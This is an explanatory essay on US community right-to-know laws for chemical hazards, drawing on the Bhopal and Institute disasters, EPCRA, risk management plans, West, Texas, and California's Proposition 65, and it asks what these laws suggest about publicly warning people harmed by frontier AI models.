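# Community right-to-know laws for industrial hazards and what they suggest for public notice of frontier AI hazards

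## Why do some laws warn neighbours as well as customers?

A right-to-know law makes a firm disclose a hazard to the people exposed to it, whether or not they have dealt with the firm. The best-known examples concern chemicals. A pesticide plant can hurt a family living downwind, a driver passing its gate or the fire crew that attends a leak, even if they are non-users, meaning people who neither bought nor use anything the plant makes. Congress passed the main American law of this kind in 1986, after two accidents at Union Carbide plants.

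### Bhopal and Institute

At about 11 p.m. on 2 December 1984, an operator at Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, in central India, noticed a small leak of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic pesticide ingredient. About two hours later, a safety valve gave way and a cloud of the gas spread over a city of a million people, most of them asleep. According to Broughton (2005), in *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath*, the hospitals did not know which gas had leaked or what it did to the body, and the city had no system for handling mass casualties.

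Residents knew even less. In *35 years of Bhopal gas tragedy*, an account from about two weeks after the release, Agarwal describes a city driver, Ramnarayan Jadav, who sensed the gas at around 11.30 p.m. but stayed where he was for another 45 minutes. Smaller leaks came about every eight days and had always passed. Agarwal thought that a siren at that hour would have let many people escape. People who ran had to guess which way to go, and police in a passing van could not tell them which direction was safe. One survivor told the Indian magazine The Week that she heard the siren at 3 a.m., when she was already vomiting blood.

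A local journalist had tried to warn the city by reporting earlier accidents at the plant and predicting worse, but state officials and the company ignored him. Sanjoy Hazarika, who covered the disaster for the New York Times, recalls this in a 2012 paper for Harvard's Shorenstein Center.

Nine days after the disaster, a congressional subcommittee met at a college in Institute, West Virginia, near the American plant where Union Carbide made the same chemical. Hazarika's paper also records that Tod Kaufman, a West Virginia state senator, asked whether people living near such plants would know what to do when the whistle sounded, or "even know what the whistle means."

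An accident at the Institute plant tested this at 9.24 a.m. on Sunday 11 August 1985, when an overheated vessel released a cloud containing a solvent and aldicarb oxime, another pesticide ingredient. According to Coppock's *Communicating Corporate Disaster*, the shift supervisor did not know exactly what had escaped, so he ran the plant's new plume-tracking program with the data for methyl isocyanate, and it predicted that the gas would stay inside the fence. The program lacked the right data because Union Carbide had loaded it with only three chemicals, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Carbide Leak Tied to Storing Gas in Steam Vessel* (1985). The cloud drifted into a residential area and across the river to a shopping centre. Since Bhopal the company and federal inspectors had closely examined the methyl isocyanate unit, but Scientific American's *Bhopal at 30* notes that nobody had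 given the aldicarb unit beside it the same attention.

Accounts still differ on how long the plant took to tell the county. The company's first press release said about five minutes, but its telephone log implied twenty, which fits the newspaper's "at least 19 minutes". Coppock attributes the log's figure to a computer error and concludes that the county was told at 9.35, eleven minutes after the release. The caller could not name the substance. The public siren sounded at some point before 10 a.m., but a canvass reported by the local press found that it had failed to warn most residents. The plant physician told area hospitals that aldicarb oxime was a very minor irritant, although a year earlier the company had placed it in the most toxic of four categories in a memo to Congress. Nearly two weeks after the leak, the Los Angeles Times (1985) reported the company's admission that the cloud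 had also contained a highly poisonous cyanide gas.

Union Carbide's spokesman, Thad Epps, defended its caution by saying that a firm that notified too readily would end up like the boy who cried wolf. By that Friday its chairman, Warren Anderson, had reversed the policy and promised to "pull the cord first" and apologise afterwards if need be. Epps's worry deserves some weight, since Jadav in Bhopal had stopped reacting. But Jadav had grown used to leaks rather than alarms, and nothing he had heard from the company helped him tell a lethal leak from a routine one.

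Coppock traces such reticence to conflicting advice inside any large company. Lawyers want to release as little as possible in case of a lawsuit, engineers want to wait until they are sure of the cause, and community-relations staff want to tell the public everything immediately. A legal duty to notify removes much of the company's choice about what to disclose and when.

### How many people the releases harmed

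Published death tolls for Bhopal range from about 2,000 to more than 25,000, largely because they count different things. In *Union of India & Ors. Versus M/S. Union Carbide Corporation & Ors* (2023), the Supreme Court of India gives the official figure as 2,660 in a 1988 High Court order, about 3,000 at the 1989 settlement, 5,295 by December 2010 and 5,479 by October 2022. The last two are death cases for the purpose of compensation. Broughton puts immediate deaths at 3,800 or more, and cites estimates of up to 10,000 for the first few days and reports of 15,000 to 20,000 premature deaths over the next two decades. *Learning from the past to plan for the future*, a history of waste policy, gives the highest toll, with 8,000 to 10,000 deaths on the first night and more than 25,000 by 1994. Broughton also gives a figure of 15,310 compensation awards, which, as he words it, refers to surviving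 relatives rather than deaths.

No count of the Bhopal deaths could have been complete. A doctor at the city's main hospital told Agarwal that families took away between 500 and 1,000 bodies before anyone registered the deaths, and many exposed people left the city for good, so later health studies could not include them. It seems safe to say that the gas killed at least 3,800 people almost immediately, that the official count is now 5,479, and that the long-run toll is probably higher, though nobody has established by how much.

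Nobody died in the Institute leak, and the injury figures are easier to reconcile. Coppock reports that hospitals treated 134 people and admitted 28, while the National Academies' *Industrial Production and Use of MIC at Bayer CropScience* gives 136 and 29. The "almost 200" in the Los Angeles Times' *Scores Hurt by Leaking Chemicals* was a first-day estimate. Wolf (1996), in *Fear and Loathing about the Public Right to Know*, gives more than 150, which none of the closer accounts supports.

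### Why a notice to neighbours is not a product label

A product label works by influencing sales. Shoppers who read it can refuse the product, choose another brand or insist on a lower price, and the maker loses money if enough of them do. Neighbours of a plant cannot apply this pressure because they are not buying anything from it. Many in Institute also earned no wages from the plant. The town was predominantly Black, and Coppock reports that the company had not hired Black workers until a few years before the leak.

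Neighbours can in principle move away, but their ability to do so depends on money. In Bhopal, the people nearest the plant were squatters who had settled on empty fields and received title deeds from the state government as an election approached. After the gas release, the authorities announced that the plant would restart on 16 December, two weeks after the disaster, to use up its remaining gas, and insisted that this was safe. By the evening of 13 December, more than 100,000 people had left the city. According to a news agency report that Agarwal quotes, the only people still in the districts closest to the danger either had their own vehicles or could not afford a ride. Advance notice did let people protect themselves, but it helped the poorest least.

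Workers fall somewhere between customers and neighbours, since they face the hazard but can bargain with their employer. American right-to-know laws covered them first. Montgomery (1986), in *Reducing the Risk of Chemical Accidents*, traces the community laws to worker laws that states began passing in the late 1970s, and counts about 23 states with a community version by 1986. Even so, he writes, most people living near American chemical plants did not know what the plants made, used or stored, and firms often regarded that information as proprietary.

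### What the notice is for

With no sale to work through, the notice has to do its work by other routes. Its advocates have claimed several.

The most obvious reason to warn neighbours is to let them protect themselves, and this was behind Kaufman's questions. A resident who knows what the siren means, and whether to shut the windows or leave, is more likely to avoid harm than one who opens the door to find out what the noise is.

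If the fire chief and the hospital have read a plant's filing, the plant's neighbours benefit even if they have never heard of the filing. Montgomery argues that local officials cannot write an adequate emergency plan unless they know which chemicals are present and where. He cites a study by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) of 6,928 accidental releases in the United States, which killed 138 people and injured 4,717. Wolf reports almost the same number of releases and deaths but only about 1,500 injuries, so the injury figure is uncertain.

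Disclosure also helps neighbours apply political pressure. Residents who know what a plant holds can lobby, testify, vote and sue, and Montgomery thought that citizen oversight might be the most important part of a national strategy. In February 2011, for example, residents of the valley sued to stop Bayer CropScience, which by then owned the Institute plant, from restarting methyl isocyanate production until federal agencies had finished their inspections. The court granted a preliminary injunction, and in March the company abandoned the restart, saying that the delay would make it miss the growing season. Disclosure law alone probably doesn't explain this outcome, because residents had been organising against the chemical since Bhopal and an explosion at the plant in 2008 had killed two workers.

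A company that must publish its emissions may cut them to avoid the shame of appearing near the top of a list. The EPA's *EPCRA Milestones Through the Years* credits public data on releases with creating a strong incentive to pollute less, but the EPA runs the programme, so the claim needs independent evidence.

The last purpose, respect, does not depend on results. On this view, anyone who endangers other people owes them an account of the danger, even if they can do nothing with the information. Broughton wrote in 2005 that Union Carbide had still not stated exactly what was in the Bhopal cloud. Part of the complaint is medical, because doctors disagreed over whether some victims had cyanide poisoning, which needs its own treatment. But survivors would have had a claim to the answer even if it could not have affected their treatment.

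A law can fail at one of these purposes and succeed at another. It may reduce emissions even if residents throw away the leaflets, or it may inform residents about a hazard when they have nowhere to go in an emergency.

### Hazards, risks and readers

A hazard is something that can cause harm, and a risk is the probability and size of that harm at the actual exposure. Bleach under the sink is a hazard, and its risk depends on whether a toddler can open the cupboard and how much he would swallow. Some of the quarrel over aldicarb oxime came from confusing the two. Union Carbide's four-category scale rated the harm a chemical could do to health, while the plant physician was telling hospitals what harm to expect from that morning's cloud. The company added that aldicarb oxime was at the low end of the top category, with about a tenth of the toxicity of methyl isocyanate. The rating and the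 reassurance could both have been honest, and a doctor treating coughing patients needed to hear both.

Notice can also be either delivered, like a boil-water leaflet that the water company pushes through the letterbox, or available to households on request, like the laboratory results in the company's files. Delivered notice takes up some of everyone's attention, including that of people who did not know there was anything to ask about. Notice on request avoids this, but mostly serves people who are already suspicious.

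Much of what firms disclose reaches the public through intermediaries. These are the journalists, campaigners, investors, insurers, researchers and officials who read the disclosures and act on them or pass them on. For example, a reporter might go through a town's restaurant inspections and name the worst kitchens in print. Another intermediary is Pam Nixon, who became ill from the 1985 leak at Institute. According to ProPublica's *How Black Communities Become Sacrifice Zones for Industrial Air Pollution*, she became an activist, spent 15 years as the environmental advocate of the state's environmental agency, and later drew nearly 300 people to an online meeting with federal officials about another carcinogenic gas. The Bhopal journalist was also an intermediary, and his case shows that the arrangement works only if somebody with power listens.

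### Three laws, and a new case

EPA's *More on EPCRA* (2021) presents the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986 (EPCRA) as a response to Bhopal. The act requires facilities to report their hazardous chemicals and releases to government bodies. Residents can ask a local emergency planning committee for much of this information and look up yearly toxic releases in the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database.

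Under the Clean Air Act, facilities that hold listed chemicals above a threshold must also file a risk management plan with the EPA. The plan covers accident prevention, and it estimates how far a worst-case release would reach and how many people live within that distance.

California's Proposition 65, passed in 1986, requires a business to warn people before knowingly exposing them to a chemical that the state lists as causing cancer or reproductive harm. This requirement covers residents and passers-by as well as customers.

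Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, now face the same question, because most of the people a model could harm are not its users. Suppose an intruder uses a model to break into a hospital's computers. The patients whose operations the hospital cancels are not the developer's customers, so they could not have refused the product or picked a safer one. A warning on the chat screen would reach only the customer, who in this case is the intruder. Legislators have begun to require public disclosures from developers, but the rules for chemical plants are hard to copy. The plant at Institute had a fence, a leak would drift with the wind, and some 3,100 residents lived within reach of a siren. An AI model available over the internet has no such neighbourhood, so it is not obvious whom its developer would have to warn.

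## What must a chemical plant tell the people who live near it?

An American chemical plant must report a great deal about itself, but it sends most of its reports to officials and almost none to its neighbours. What a household learns therefore depends heavily on how well a local committee does its job.

### The committee and its plan

Under section 301 of EPCRA, each governor appoints a state emergency response commission, which divides the state into planning districts and appoints a local emergency planning committee (LEPC) for each one. The U.S. Code's *Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know* (2017) requires each LEPC to include elected officials, police, fire, health, hospital and transport staff, journalists, community groups, and the owners or operators of the plants.

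Sections 302 and 303 apply to any facility that holds more than the threshold planning quantity of an extremely hazardous substance, a legal category of about 355 chemicals. The threshold ranges from 1 to 10,000 pounds, depending on the chemical (EPA, 2019). A firm that crosses it has 60 days to tell the state commission and the LEPC. It must then appoint an emergency coordinator, report relevant changes promptly, and hand over any information the committee requests for its plan. The law does not fix the form or contents of this information, so a determined committee can find out much more about a plant than a resident can.

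The committee must write an emergency plan and review it every year. The plan must identify the plants, the roads and railways that carry their chemicals, and vulnerable places nearby, such as hospitals. It must include evacuation routes, training and drills. It must also explain how officials will detect a release, work out whom it is likely to reach, and warn the public. These warning procedures would have answered Kaufman's question about the whistle, at least on paper. They are also the closest EPCRA comes to guaranteeing residents a warning, and carrying them out is mostly up to the committee.

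Residents can read the plan and comment on it at public meetings. EPA's *Chapter 8. EPCRA Section 324* (2022) encourages committees to use these meetings to explain what people should do in an emergency and how the warning will reach them, for example by television or radio.

### When something leaks

Section 304 covers accidental releases. Each chemical has a reportable quantity, and if a plant releases at least that much within 24 hours, the owner must immediately notify the LEPC's emergency coordinator and the state commission. EPA's *Overview of EPCRA Sections 302 to 312* (2022) defines "immediate" as within 15 minutes. The duty applies to the extremely hazardous substances and to more than 800 chemicals listed under the federal Superfund law. Releases that expose only people on the site are exempt.

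The caller must name the chemical, estimate how much escaped, and give the time and duration of the release. The caller must also describe the health risks and any precautions people should take, including evacuation, but only has to report what the plant knows at the time, and only if this does not delay the response. By that standard, the 1985 call from the Institute plant might have been lawful, even though the caller did not name the substance.

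The call goes to officials so that they can protect the community. Residents depend on those officials to warn them by sounding a siren, sending an alert or knocking on doors.

The owner must also send a written follow-up notice as soon as practicable, which EPA's *Summary of EPCRA Regulations and Stakeholder Responsibilities* (2022) puts at 30 days or less. The notice updates the first report, describes what the plant did to contain the release, and gives medical advice for people who were exposed. It is a public document, unlike the telephone call. People who breathed the chemical can therefore find out what it was, but they may have to wait up to a month and must know to ask for the notice.

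That assumes the notice arrived and somebody kept it. EPA's *National Survey of State Emergency Response Commissions* (2023) reports states' answers to a questionnaire sent out in October 2021. Some states said they received follow-up reports for only a portion of releases, and 21 said they did not track release notifications at all.

Failing to notify carries the heaviest penalties in the act. Civil penalties can reach $25,000 a day, before adjustments for inflation, and anyone who knowingly and wilfully fails to give notice can be imprisoned for up to two years.

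### What the plant stores and what it emits

The inventory duties in sections 311 and 312 cover many more chemicals than the planning duties do. They apply to any chemical for which workplace safety law requires a data sheet, a document describing its properties and health effects. The usual threshold is 10,000 pounds. For an extremely hazardous substance, it is 500 pounds or the planning threshold, whichever is lower. Within three months of acquiring such a chemical, the firm must send the data sheet, or a list of its chemicals, to the LEPC, the state commission and the fire department.

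The plant must then send the same three bodies an inventory by 1 March each year, covering the previous calendar year. The statute describes two versions. A Tier I form gives total amounts for each type of hazard, while a Tier II form lists each chemical, how much of it the plant held, and how and where it was stored. The amounts are given in ranges. The statute requires Tier II only when an official asks for it, but EPA's guidance now treats Tier II, or a state equivalent, as the normal yearly report. Fire departments can also inspect the site and demand the specific location of each chemical.

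States counted about 663,000 facilities that filed Tier II reports for 2020, and about 108,000 of them held extremely hazardous substances. These are slight undercounts because a few states had no figures ready. The law exempts some substances, including food, drugs, household products, chemicals in routine farm use, and fertiliser that a retailer holds for sale to the final customer. One state told EPA it struggled to work out which fertiliser counts as retail.

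Section 313 created the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI), which covers routine emissions as well as accidents. A facility must report if it belongs to a covered industry, has at least ten full-time employees, and exceeds a yearly threshold for a listed chemical. For most chemicals, the threshold is 25,000 pounds manufactured or processed, or 10,000 pounds used in some other way. Reports are due on 1 July and give the quantities released to air, water and land during the previous year. According to EPA's *It's Your Right to Know*, about 20,000 facilities report on more than 500 chemicals.

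Annual release reporting is the easiest part of EPCRA for residents to use, because the data goes to the EPA, which puts it online. Anyone can look up a factory, see its releases on a map and compare it with others. But the data is slow and fairly coarse. The EPA publishes preliminary figures in late July, so the public first sees a release from January 2025 in July 2026. Firms may report reasonable estimates, since the statute doesn't require them to install new monitors. And a yearly total doesn't show whether a plant leaked a little every day or everything in one afternoon.

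The quantities also describe a hazard rather than a risk. EPA publishes screening scores that combine the amount of a chemical released, its toxicity and people's potential exposure to it. The scores help people decide which factory to ask about first, but they don't estimate anyone's chance of falling ill.

### How a resident gets the papers

Section 324 opens most of these documents to the public. A resident can read the emergency plan, data sheets, inventories and follow-up notices during working hours at a place officials choose. Once a year, the LEPC must announce in local newspapers that the documents exist and where to find them. A county checklist, *What is your LEPC Required to Do* (2026), also allows notice on a website, on social media or on the county bulletin board.

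Montana DES's *Sample Public Notice or News Release* is an example of what residents see. It cites the relevant sections of EPCRA, lists the types of document on file, and leaves a blank for the name of the office, but it has no space for the name of a plant or a chemical. This is the only notice that EPCRA requires for the whole community in an ordinary year, and a reader who did not already suspect something would have little reason to act on it.

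A resident who wants Tier II information must request it in writing and name a specific plant, so she has to know which plant to ask about. If officials do not have the form and the plant held less than 10,000 pounds of the chemical, she must also explain why she wants the information, and officials can decline to obtain it. They have 45 days to reply. The plant's owner can require them to withhold where in the plant the chemical is kept.

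Very few people seem to request this information. When EPA asked the state commissions how many public requests they had received in 2020, eight said none, eleven said one to five, four said fewer than a hundred, and one reported 600. These figures would not include requests made directly to LEPCs, and 2020 was an unusual year, so total demand was probably higher. Still, the numbers are tiny next to 663,000 facilities. Cost is unlikely to be the reason, because most states send the information electronically, and those that email it charge nothing.

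Under section 322, a firm can keep only the specific identity of a chemical secret. It must still name the chemical's general class and justify its claim of secrecy to the EPA. It must show that it has protected the secret, that no other law requires disclosure, that disclosure would probably cause it substantial competitive harm, and that a rival could not easily discover the chemical by reverse engineering. Anyone can petition the EPA to reject the claim, and a firm that makes a frivolous claim can be fined $25,000.

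The trade-secret provision does not cover release notices, so a firm cannot use it to hide the name of a gas that has just escaped. Doctors and nurses have a separate right to the chemical's identity, and in an emergency the firm must give it to them immediately, without waiting for a confidentiality agreement. These rules address the problem that hospitals faced in Bhopal, but only if the firm knows what it released.

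Section 326 allows any person to sue a firm that fails to file a follow-up notice, data sheet, inventory or TRI form, but not one that fails to make the immediate telephone call. Residents can also sue a state that fails to answer a Tier II request within 120 days. The U.S. Code gives them no equivalent right to sue an LEPC that never writes its plan.

Anyone who wants to sue must give 60 days' notice, and cannot sue if the EPA is already diligently pursuing the same violation. The Supreme Court further weakened the right to sue in *Steel Co. v. Citizens for a Better Environment* (1998). A Chicago manufacturer had failed to file for years, but submitted its overdue forms after an environmental group gave notice. The Court held that the group had no standing to sue over violations that were entirely in the past, because none of the remedies it sought would make up for the late filing. A firm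 can therefore often avoid a citizen suit by filing its overdue forms after it receives notice, although its neighbours do then get the information.

### The risk management plan

EPCRA requires a plant to tell officials what chemicals it holds, but not how it prevents accidents. The plant must explain that in a risk management plan (RMP) if the amount of a listed chemical in a single process is above a set threshold. The list contains 77 toxic substances and 63 flammable ones, and many kinds of facilities besides chemical manufacturers use them. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) lists food and drink makers, farm suppliers, paper mills, warehouses and utilities among those affected.

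The rule assigns each process to one of three program levels:

- Program 1 is for processes whose worst-case release would not reach the public and which have had no accident with serious offsite effects in the past five years. The plant must also have coordinated its emergency procedures with local responders.
- Program 3 is for processes that do not qualify for Program 1 and either belong to certain industries, such as oil refining, or fall under the federal workplace standard for highly hazardous chemicals.
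- Program 2 takes everything else.

A plant's program level determines how much prevention work it must do. Under Program 3, it must systematically study what could go wrong in the process and update the study every five years. It needs written operating procedures, training, equipment inspections, and a review before anyone changes the process. It must also investigate serious incidents and near misses. Program 2 imposes fewer and simpler duties, and Program 1 adds little beyond the analysis showing that a release would not reach the public.

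Each plan includes a five-year history of accidental releases that killed or injured someone or did significant damage on the site, or that are known to have caused deaths, injuries, evacuations, sheltering indoors or damage outside it. For each release, the plant gives the date, chemical, quantity, weather, consequences, known causes and any changes it made afterwards. A neighbour would probably find this the most useful part of the plan, because it records what has actually gone wrong. However, the plant does not have to include near misses.

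The requirements for the emergency response program vary with who will deal with a release. If the plant's own employees will, they need equipment, training and a written plan that explains how they will inform the public and local responders. If the plant will rely on the fire department, it must coordinate with local responders and, for toxic chemicals, make sure the community's emergency plan includes the plant. This part of the RMP therefore also depends on a working LEPC.

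A facility must update its plan at least every five years, or sooner after certain changes. The rule's details have changed repeatedly since 2017, and in February 2026 the EPA proposed to rescind or modify several requirements it had added in 2024.

### How far a release could reach

The offsite consequence analysis shows whether a release could reach a particular house, which EPCRA's inventories do not. The plant must analyse a worst-case scenario and, unless all of its processes are in Program 1, at least one alternative scenario that is more plausible.

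*Offsite Consequence Analysis*, a chapter of guidance on the rule, defines the worst case as the release whose dangerous effects extend the greatest distance. For a toxic gas, the plant assumes that the largest amount a single vessel or pipe can hold all escapes over ten minutes. It also assumes a wind of only 1.5 metres per second and very stable air, as on a calm, clear night, so that the gas mixes slowly with the surrounding air and stays concentrated.

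The plant may count on passive safeguards, such as a wall or an enclosed building, which work without power or human action, but not on sprinklers, alarms or an operator shutting a valve.

Next, the plant works out how far the cloud would travel before its concentration fell to the toxic endpoint. For chlorine, the endpoint is 0.0087 milligrams per litre of air, or about 3 parts per million. Nearly everyone could breathe air at this concentration for up to an hour without irreversible harm or symptoms that would stop them from escaping. Many people within that distance would therefore survive the release, although those close to the plant could be in much greater danger.

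Flammable chemicals need a different calculation, because the main concern is an explosion. The endpoint is a pressure wave of 1 pound per square inch, enough to break windows and damage houses. EPA's simple method compares the energy in the fuel with that in TNT:

D = 17 × (0.1 × W × H ÷ H_TNT)^(1/3)

D is the distance in metres, W is the weight of fuel in kilograms, and H and H_TNT are the energy released by a kilogram of the fuel and a kilogram of TNT, respectively. The factor of 0.1 comes from assuming that a tenth of the fuel contributes to the blast. Because of the cube root, a tank eight times as large only doubles the distance.

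The plant then draws a circle around the site with this distance as its radius. It uses census data to estimate how many people live inside and notes whether the circle contains schools, hospitals, parks or similar places. The circle covers every direction because nobody knows in advance which way the wind will blow. The wind would carry a real cloud in one direction, so most people in the circle would probably not breathe it.

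For the alternative scenario, the plant chooses a more likely accident, such as a torn hose or a leaking valve. It can assume more typical weather and account for active safeguards. The resulting distance is usually much shorter and often more useful for planning a drill.

Industry has long complained that the worst case is unrealistic. The Chlorine Institute's *Guidance on Estimating the Area Affected by a Chlorine Release* calls EPA's assumptions "in most cases, highly unlikely to occur". EPA says its simple methods may overestimate distances, and it allows plants to use more complex models. These are good reasons not to treat the circle as a forecast. But the method can also understate the danger, because it covers only one vessel at a time, and an earthquake or a large fire could break several.

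A plant with several toxic chemicals has to report only the worst-case scenario that reaches furthest. Its neighbours would see one worst-case distance for all of them, although the alternative scenarios cover each toxic chemical separately.

### An invented chlorine plant

Suppose a factory with 30 employees makes bleach from chlorine. It keeps four one-ton cylinders connected to its process, each containing 2,000 pounds, and goes through 80,000 pounds a year. The federal thresholds for chlorine are low enough that every duty applies:

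| Duty | Threshold for chlorine | The factory |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency planning (302–303) | 100 pounds on site | Holds 8,000 pounds, so it must notify the LEPC and help with the plan |
| Release notice (304) | 10 pounds within 24 hours | Must report any leak this large that reaches beyond the site |
| Inventory (311–312) | 100 pounds on site | Files a data sheet or list, then a form every March |
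| TRI (313) | 25,000 pounds processed in a year | Processes 80,000 pounds, so it reports its emissions |
| RMP | 2,500 pounds in one process | Holds 8,000 pounds, so it files a plan |

The factory's process falls under Program 3, because it exceeds the 1,500-pound limit for chlorine in the federal workplace standard.

For the worst case, the factory assumes that one cylinder empties in ten minutes, a rate of 200 pounds a minute. For that rate, the chlorine table in EPA's *Guidance for Offsite Consequence Analysis* (2013) gives a distance to the endpoint of about 3 miles in open country and 1.3 miles in a built-up area, where buildings stir up the air and dilute the gas. The circle covers about 28 square miles in open country and 5 in a built-up area.

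A resident who lives two miles away is inside the circle, and counted in its population estimate, if the factory classes its surroundings as rural, but outside it if the factory classes them as urban. The cylinders are the same in both cases, and a real cloud would not stop exactly at either boundary.

In an ordinary year, neither law requires anyone to send her anything. She might see the LEPC's annual notice in the newspaper, but it doesn't have to mention chlorine or the factory. If a cylinder burst, the county should warn her, assuming its emergency plan covers the factory and its sirens or phone alerts work.

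She could find out quite a lot by asking. The LEPC should be able to give her:

- the emergency plan, including evacuation routes
- the data sheet for chlorine
- the factory's latest inventory form, which would show the amount as a range, such as 5,000 to 9,999 pounds
- the written follow-up notice for any reportable leak.

She can look up the factory's yearly chlorine emissions online. She can also request the accident history and prevention sections of the RMP, but federal restrictions normally require her to visit a reading room to see the worst-case distance.

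Other information is not available to her. The owner can have the cylinders' location removed from the inventory form. The detailed study of how the process could fail stays at the factory, because the RMP includes only a summary of the prevention program. The inventory describes last year, so she cannot find out how much chlorine is there today. Neither law requires the factory to estimate how likely a cylinder is to burst, so even a resident who obtained every public document would know much more about the hazard than about the risk.

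If the factory kept only one cylinder on site at a time, it would hold 2,000 pounds, which is below the RMP threshold, and would not have to file an RMP. Its worst case would be the same, because the calculation uses a single cylinder. The exemption has some logic, since a leak would probably be less likely with fewer cylinders, but the resident would lose her only official estimate of how far the gas could travel. EPCRA's planning and inventory duties would still apply.

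### The condition of the committees

All of this works much better for residents with a functioning local emergency planning committee, and many may not have one. States set up more than 4,000 committees after 1986. In a survey EPA published in 2023, they reported 2,554 active committees and 1,236 inactive or of unknown status. Some of the decline is due to several states merging small committees into regional ones.

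The 1,236 figure includes 635 committees that states described as inactive and 601 whose status they did not know. The inactive share is therefore 17% if all the unknown committees are active and 33% if none of them are. The count omits one state, which originally had 66 committees and did not have the resources to find out their status.

To count as "active," a committee needed to have done only one of several things in the past year, such as meeting regularly, running an exercise, or providing Tier II information on request. It could therefore qualify without having tested its plan.

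It is hard to tell whether more committees have become inactive over time. A 1994 survey of 1,151 committees for EPA found that 21% were inactive or defunct, disproportionately in rural areas. When EPA contacted all 4,145 known committees in 1999, only about half replied, and of the 1,711 that completed the full questionnaire, 467 (27%) were inactive. Inactive committees were presumably less likely to answer, so the true share in 1999 may have been higher. The three surveys used different methods, but together they suggest that for decades a substantial minority of committees have been inactive.

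The states also reported that 327 committees had no emergency plan of any kind, and they could not say what sort of plan, if any, another 451 had. Almost half of all committees relied on a general plan for all types of disaster. EPA says that such a plan should cover chemical hazards, but the survey did not check whether each one did.

The most common explanation was a lack of money and staff. About 23 state commissions had no operating budget for EPCRA, and 21 said a shortage of funds had stopped them from helping LEPCs write or practise their plans. Several added that people conclude an unfunded duty is not important.

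The lack of capacity also affects the quality of the filings. Thirty-two states had no process for finding firms that had never filed an inventory, perhaps because the firms did not know they had to. One state sends people to drive around looking for tanks and drums, and has brought 120 new facilities into compliance this way. Only five states said they had ever taken action against a facility for failing to submit a Tier II form, although many refer such cases to the EPA.

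The EPA cannot easily identify the most dangerous gaps, which are districts with hazardous chemicals but no active committee. It knows which districts have inactive committees, but it does not receive the Tier II reports that list the chemicals there. Those reports go to the states and to local bodies, some of which have stopped working.

### West, Texas

EPA's *SERC Survey*, which makes the agency's case for questioning the states, cites Bhopal and West, Texas, as examples of accidents whose effects emergency plans should reduce. The authorities in West had received the important information before the accident.

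On the evening of 17 April 2013, a fire broke out at the West Fertilizer Company, which stored fertiliser and sold it to local farmers. Volunteer firefighters went to fight it. About 20 minutes after the first emergency call, ammonium nitrate in the building exploded. The blast killed 12 emergency responders and three members of the public, injured more than 260 people, and damaged over 150 buildings, including schools, a nursing home and a block of flats.

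The company had reported up to 270 tons of ammonium nitrate to the Texas Department of State Health Services in its inventory filing for 2012. But the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the explosion, found that the county had no emergency response plan for the plant and that the community was unaware of the danger. It also found that the firefighters had not had enough training on how ammonium nitrate behaves in a fire.

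Part of the problem was how the laws classify chemicals. Ammonium nitrate is not an extremely hazardous substance under EPCRA, so the LEPC had no specific duty to plan for it. It is not on the RMP list either. The company had filed an RMP for its ammonia tanks, but the worst case in that plan was a gas leak, so someone who read only the RMP would have prepared for a leak rather than an explosion.

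Despite the gap in the lists, the county should have included the plant in its emergency plan, because ammonia is an extremely hazardous substance and the company held far more than the planning threshold of 500 pounds. A committee preparing for an ammonia leak would have had good reason to look at the rest of the plant's inventory.

A plan might not have prevented the fire. The Chemical Safety Board could not determine its cause, though the federal explosives bureau announced in 2016 that someone had set it deliberately. But most of the dead were people who had come to help, and the standard advice for a large fire involving ammonium nitrate is to withdraw and evacuate the area. The filing could have saved them only if someone had read it, recognised what 270 tons of the chemical could do, and told the fire department before the call came in.

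## How does California warn people who are exposed without buying anything?

EPCRA leaves it to officials to tell residents about chemical hazards, whereas California's Proposition 65 requires businesses to warn people before exposing them, even if nobody has asked. Proposition 65 covers only chemicals that cause cancer or reproductive harm, so it deals with slower harms than a gas leak.

California voters passed Proposition 65, the Safe Drinking Water and Toxic Enforcement Act, by ballot initiative in 1986. In *Proposition 65*, written testimony to a state assembly committee, Polsky (2017) says the law's supporters expected other states, and eventually Congress, to copy it. The law never spread nationwide. Polsky used to enforce it at the state attorney general's office and strongly supports it, so her testimony is more reliable on how the law operates than on its effectiveness.

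### From the list to the warning

A state agency, the Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment (OEHHA), keeps the list of several hundred chemicals. Two scientific committees advise it, one on carcinogens and one on reproductive and developmental harm. OEHHA can also add a chemical without a committee vote, for example because the International Agency for Research on Cancer has identified it as a cause of cancer. Currently, a committee can act only if a majority of its appointed members vote in favour, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against. OEHHA's *Proposed Draft Regulatory Text for Pre-Regulatory Public Workshop* (2026) would require only a majority of the members present.

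The list covers only chemicals that cause cancer or reproductive harm, so it leaves out many other harmful ones, such as those that cause only asthma, rashes or nerve damage.

Starting a year after OEHHA lists a chemical, businesses must give a "clear and reasonable" warning before knowingly exposing anyone to it. The warning must be understandable, and people must be likely to see it before the exposure. Polsky mentions manufacturers who tried printing their warnings in tiny dark yellow letters on a light yellow label.

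"Knowingly" means that the business knows it is exposing people to the chemical. It does not have to know that the exposure is illegal or intend any harm. Polsky compares this to speeding, where a driver can't escape a ticket by saying she missed the sign. But a chemical's presence alone does not trigger the duty to warn. An airline doesn't have to warn passengers about lead inside the baggage hold, because they will never touch it.

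Businesses with fewer than ten employees are exempt from the duty to warn, however dangerous the exposure.

Proposition 65 also bans businesses from knowingly discharging listed chemicals into sources of drinking water. A business can expose people to the chemicals in other ways as long as it warns them, but a warning does not make such a discharge legal. The drafters cared particularly about the ban, but Polsky reports very little enforcement of it in the law's first thirty years.

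### Exposures too small to need a warning

A business does not have to warn about very small exposures. San Mateo County Community College District's *What is Proposition 65?* gives the two levels that matter:

- For a chemical that causes cancer, the limit is the exposure calculated to cause no more than one extra case among 100,000 people exposed over a 70-year lifetime.
- For a chemical that causes reproductive harm, the limit is one thousandth of the dose that has no observable effect.

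If everyone in a town of 100,000 took in exactly the cancer limit every day for life, the calculation would predict at most one additional cancer. The reproductive limit is based on a safety margin rather than a probability. If a chemical has no observable effect at 5 milligrams a day, a business would have to warn about exposures above 5 micrograms a day, but someone who took in 10 micrograms would still get only a five-hundredth of the no-effect dose. Two warnings can therefore look equally serious even though the evidence behind them is quite different.

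OEHHA publishes the limit for some chemicals. For others, the two sides in a lawsuit have to present their own evidence about what the limit should be.

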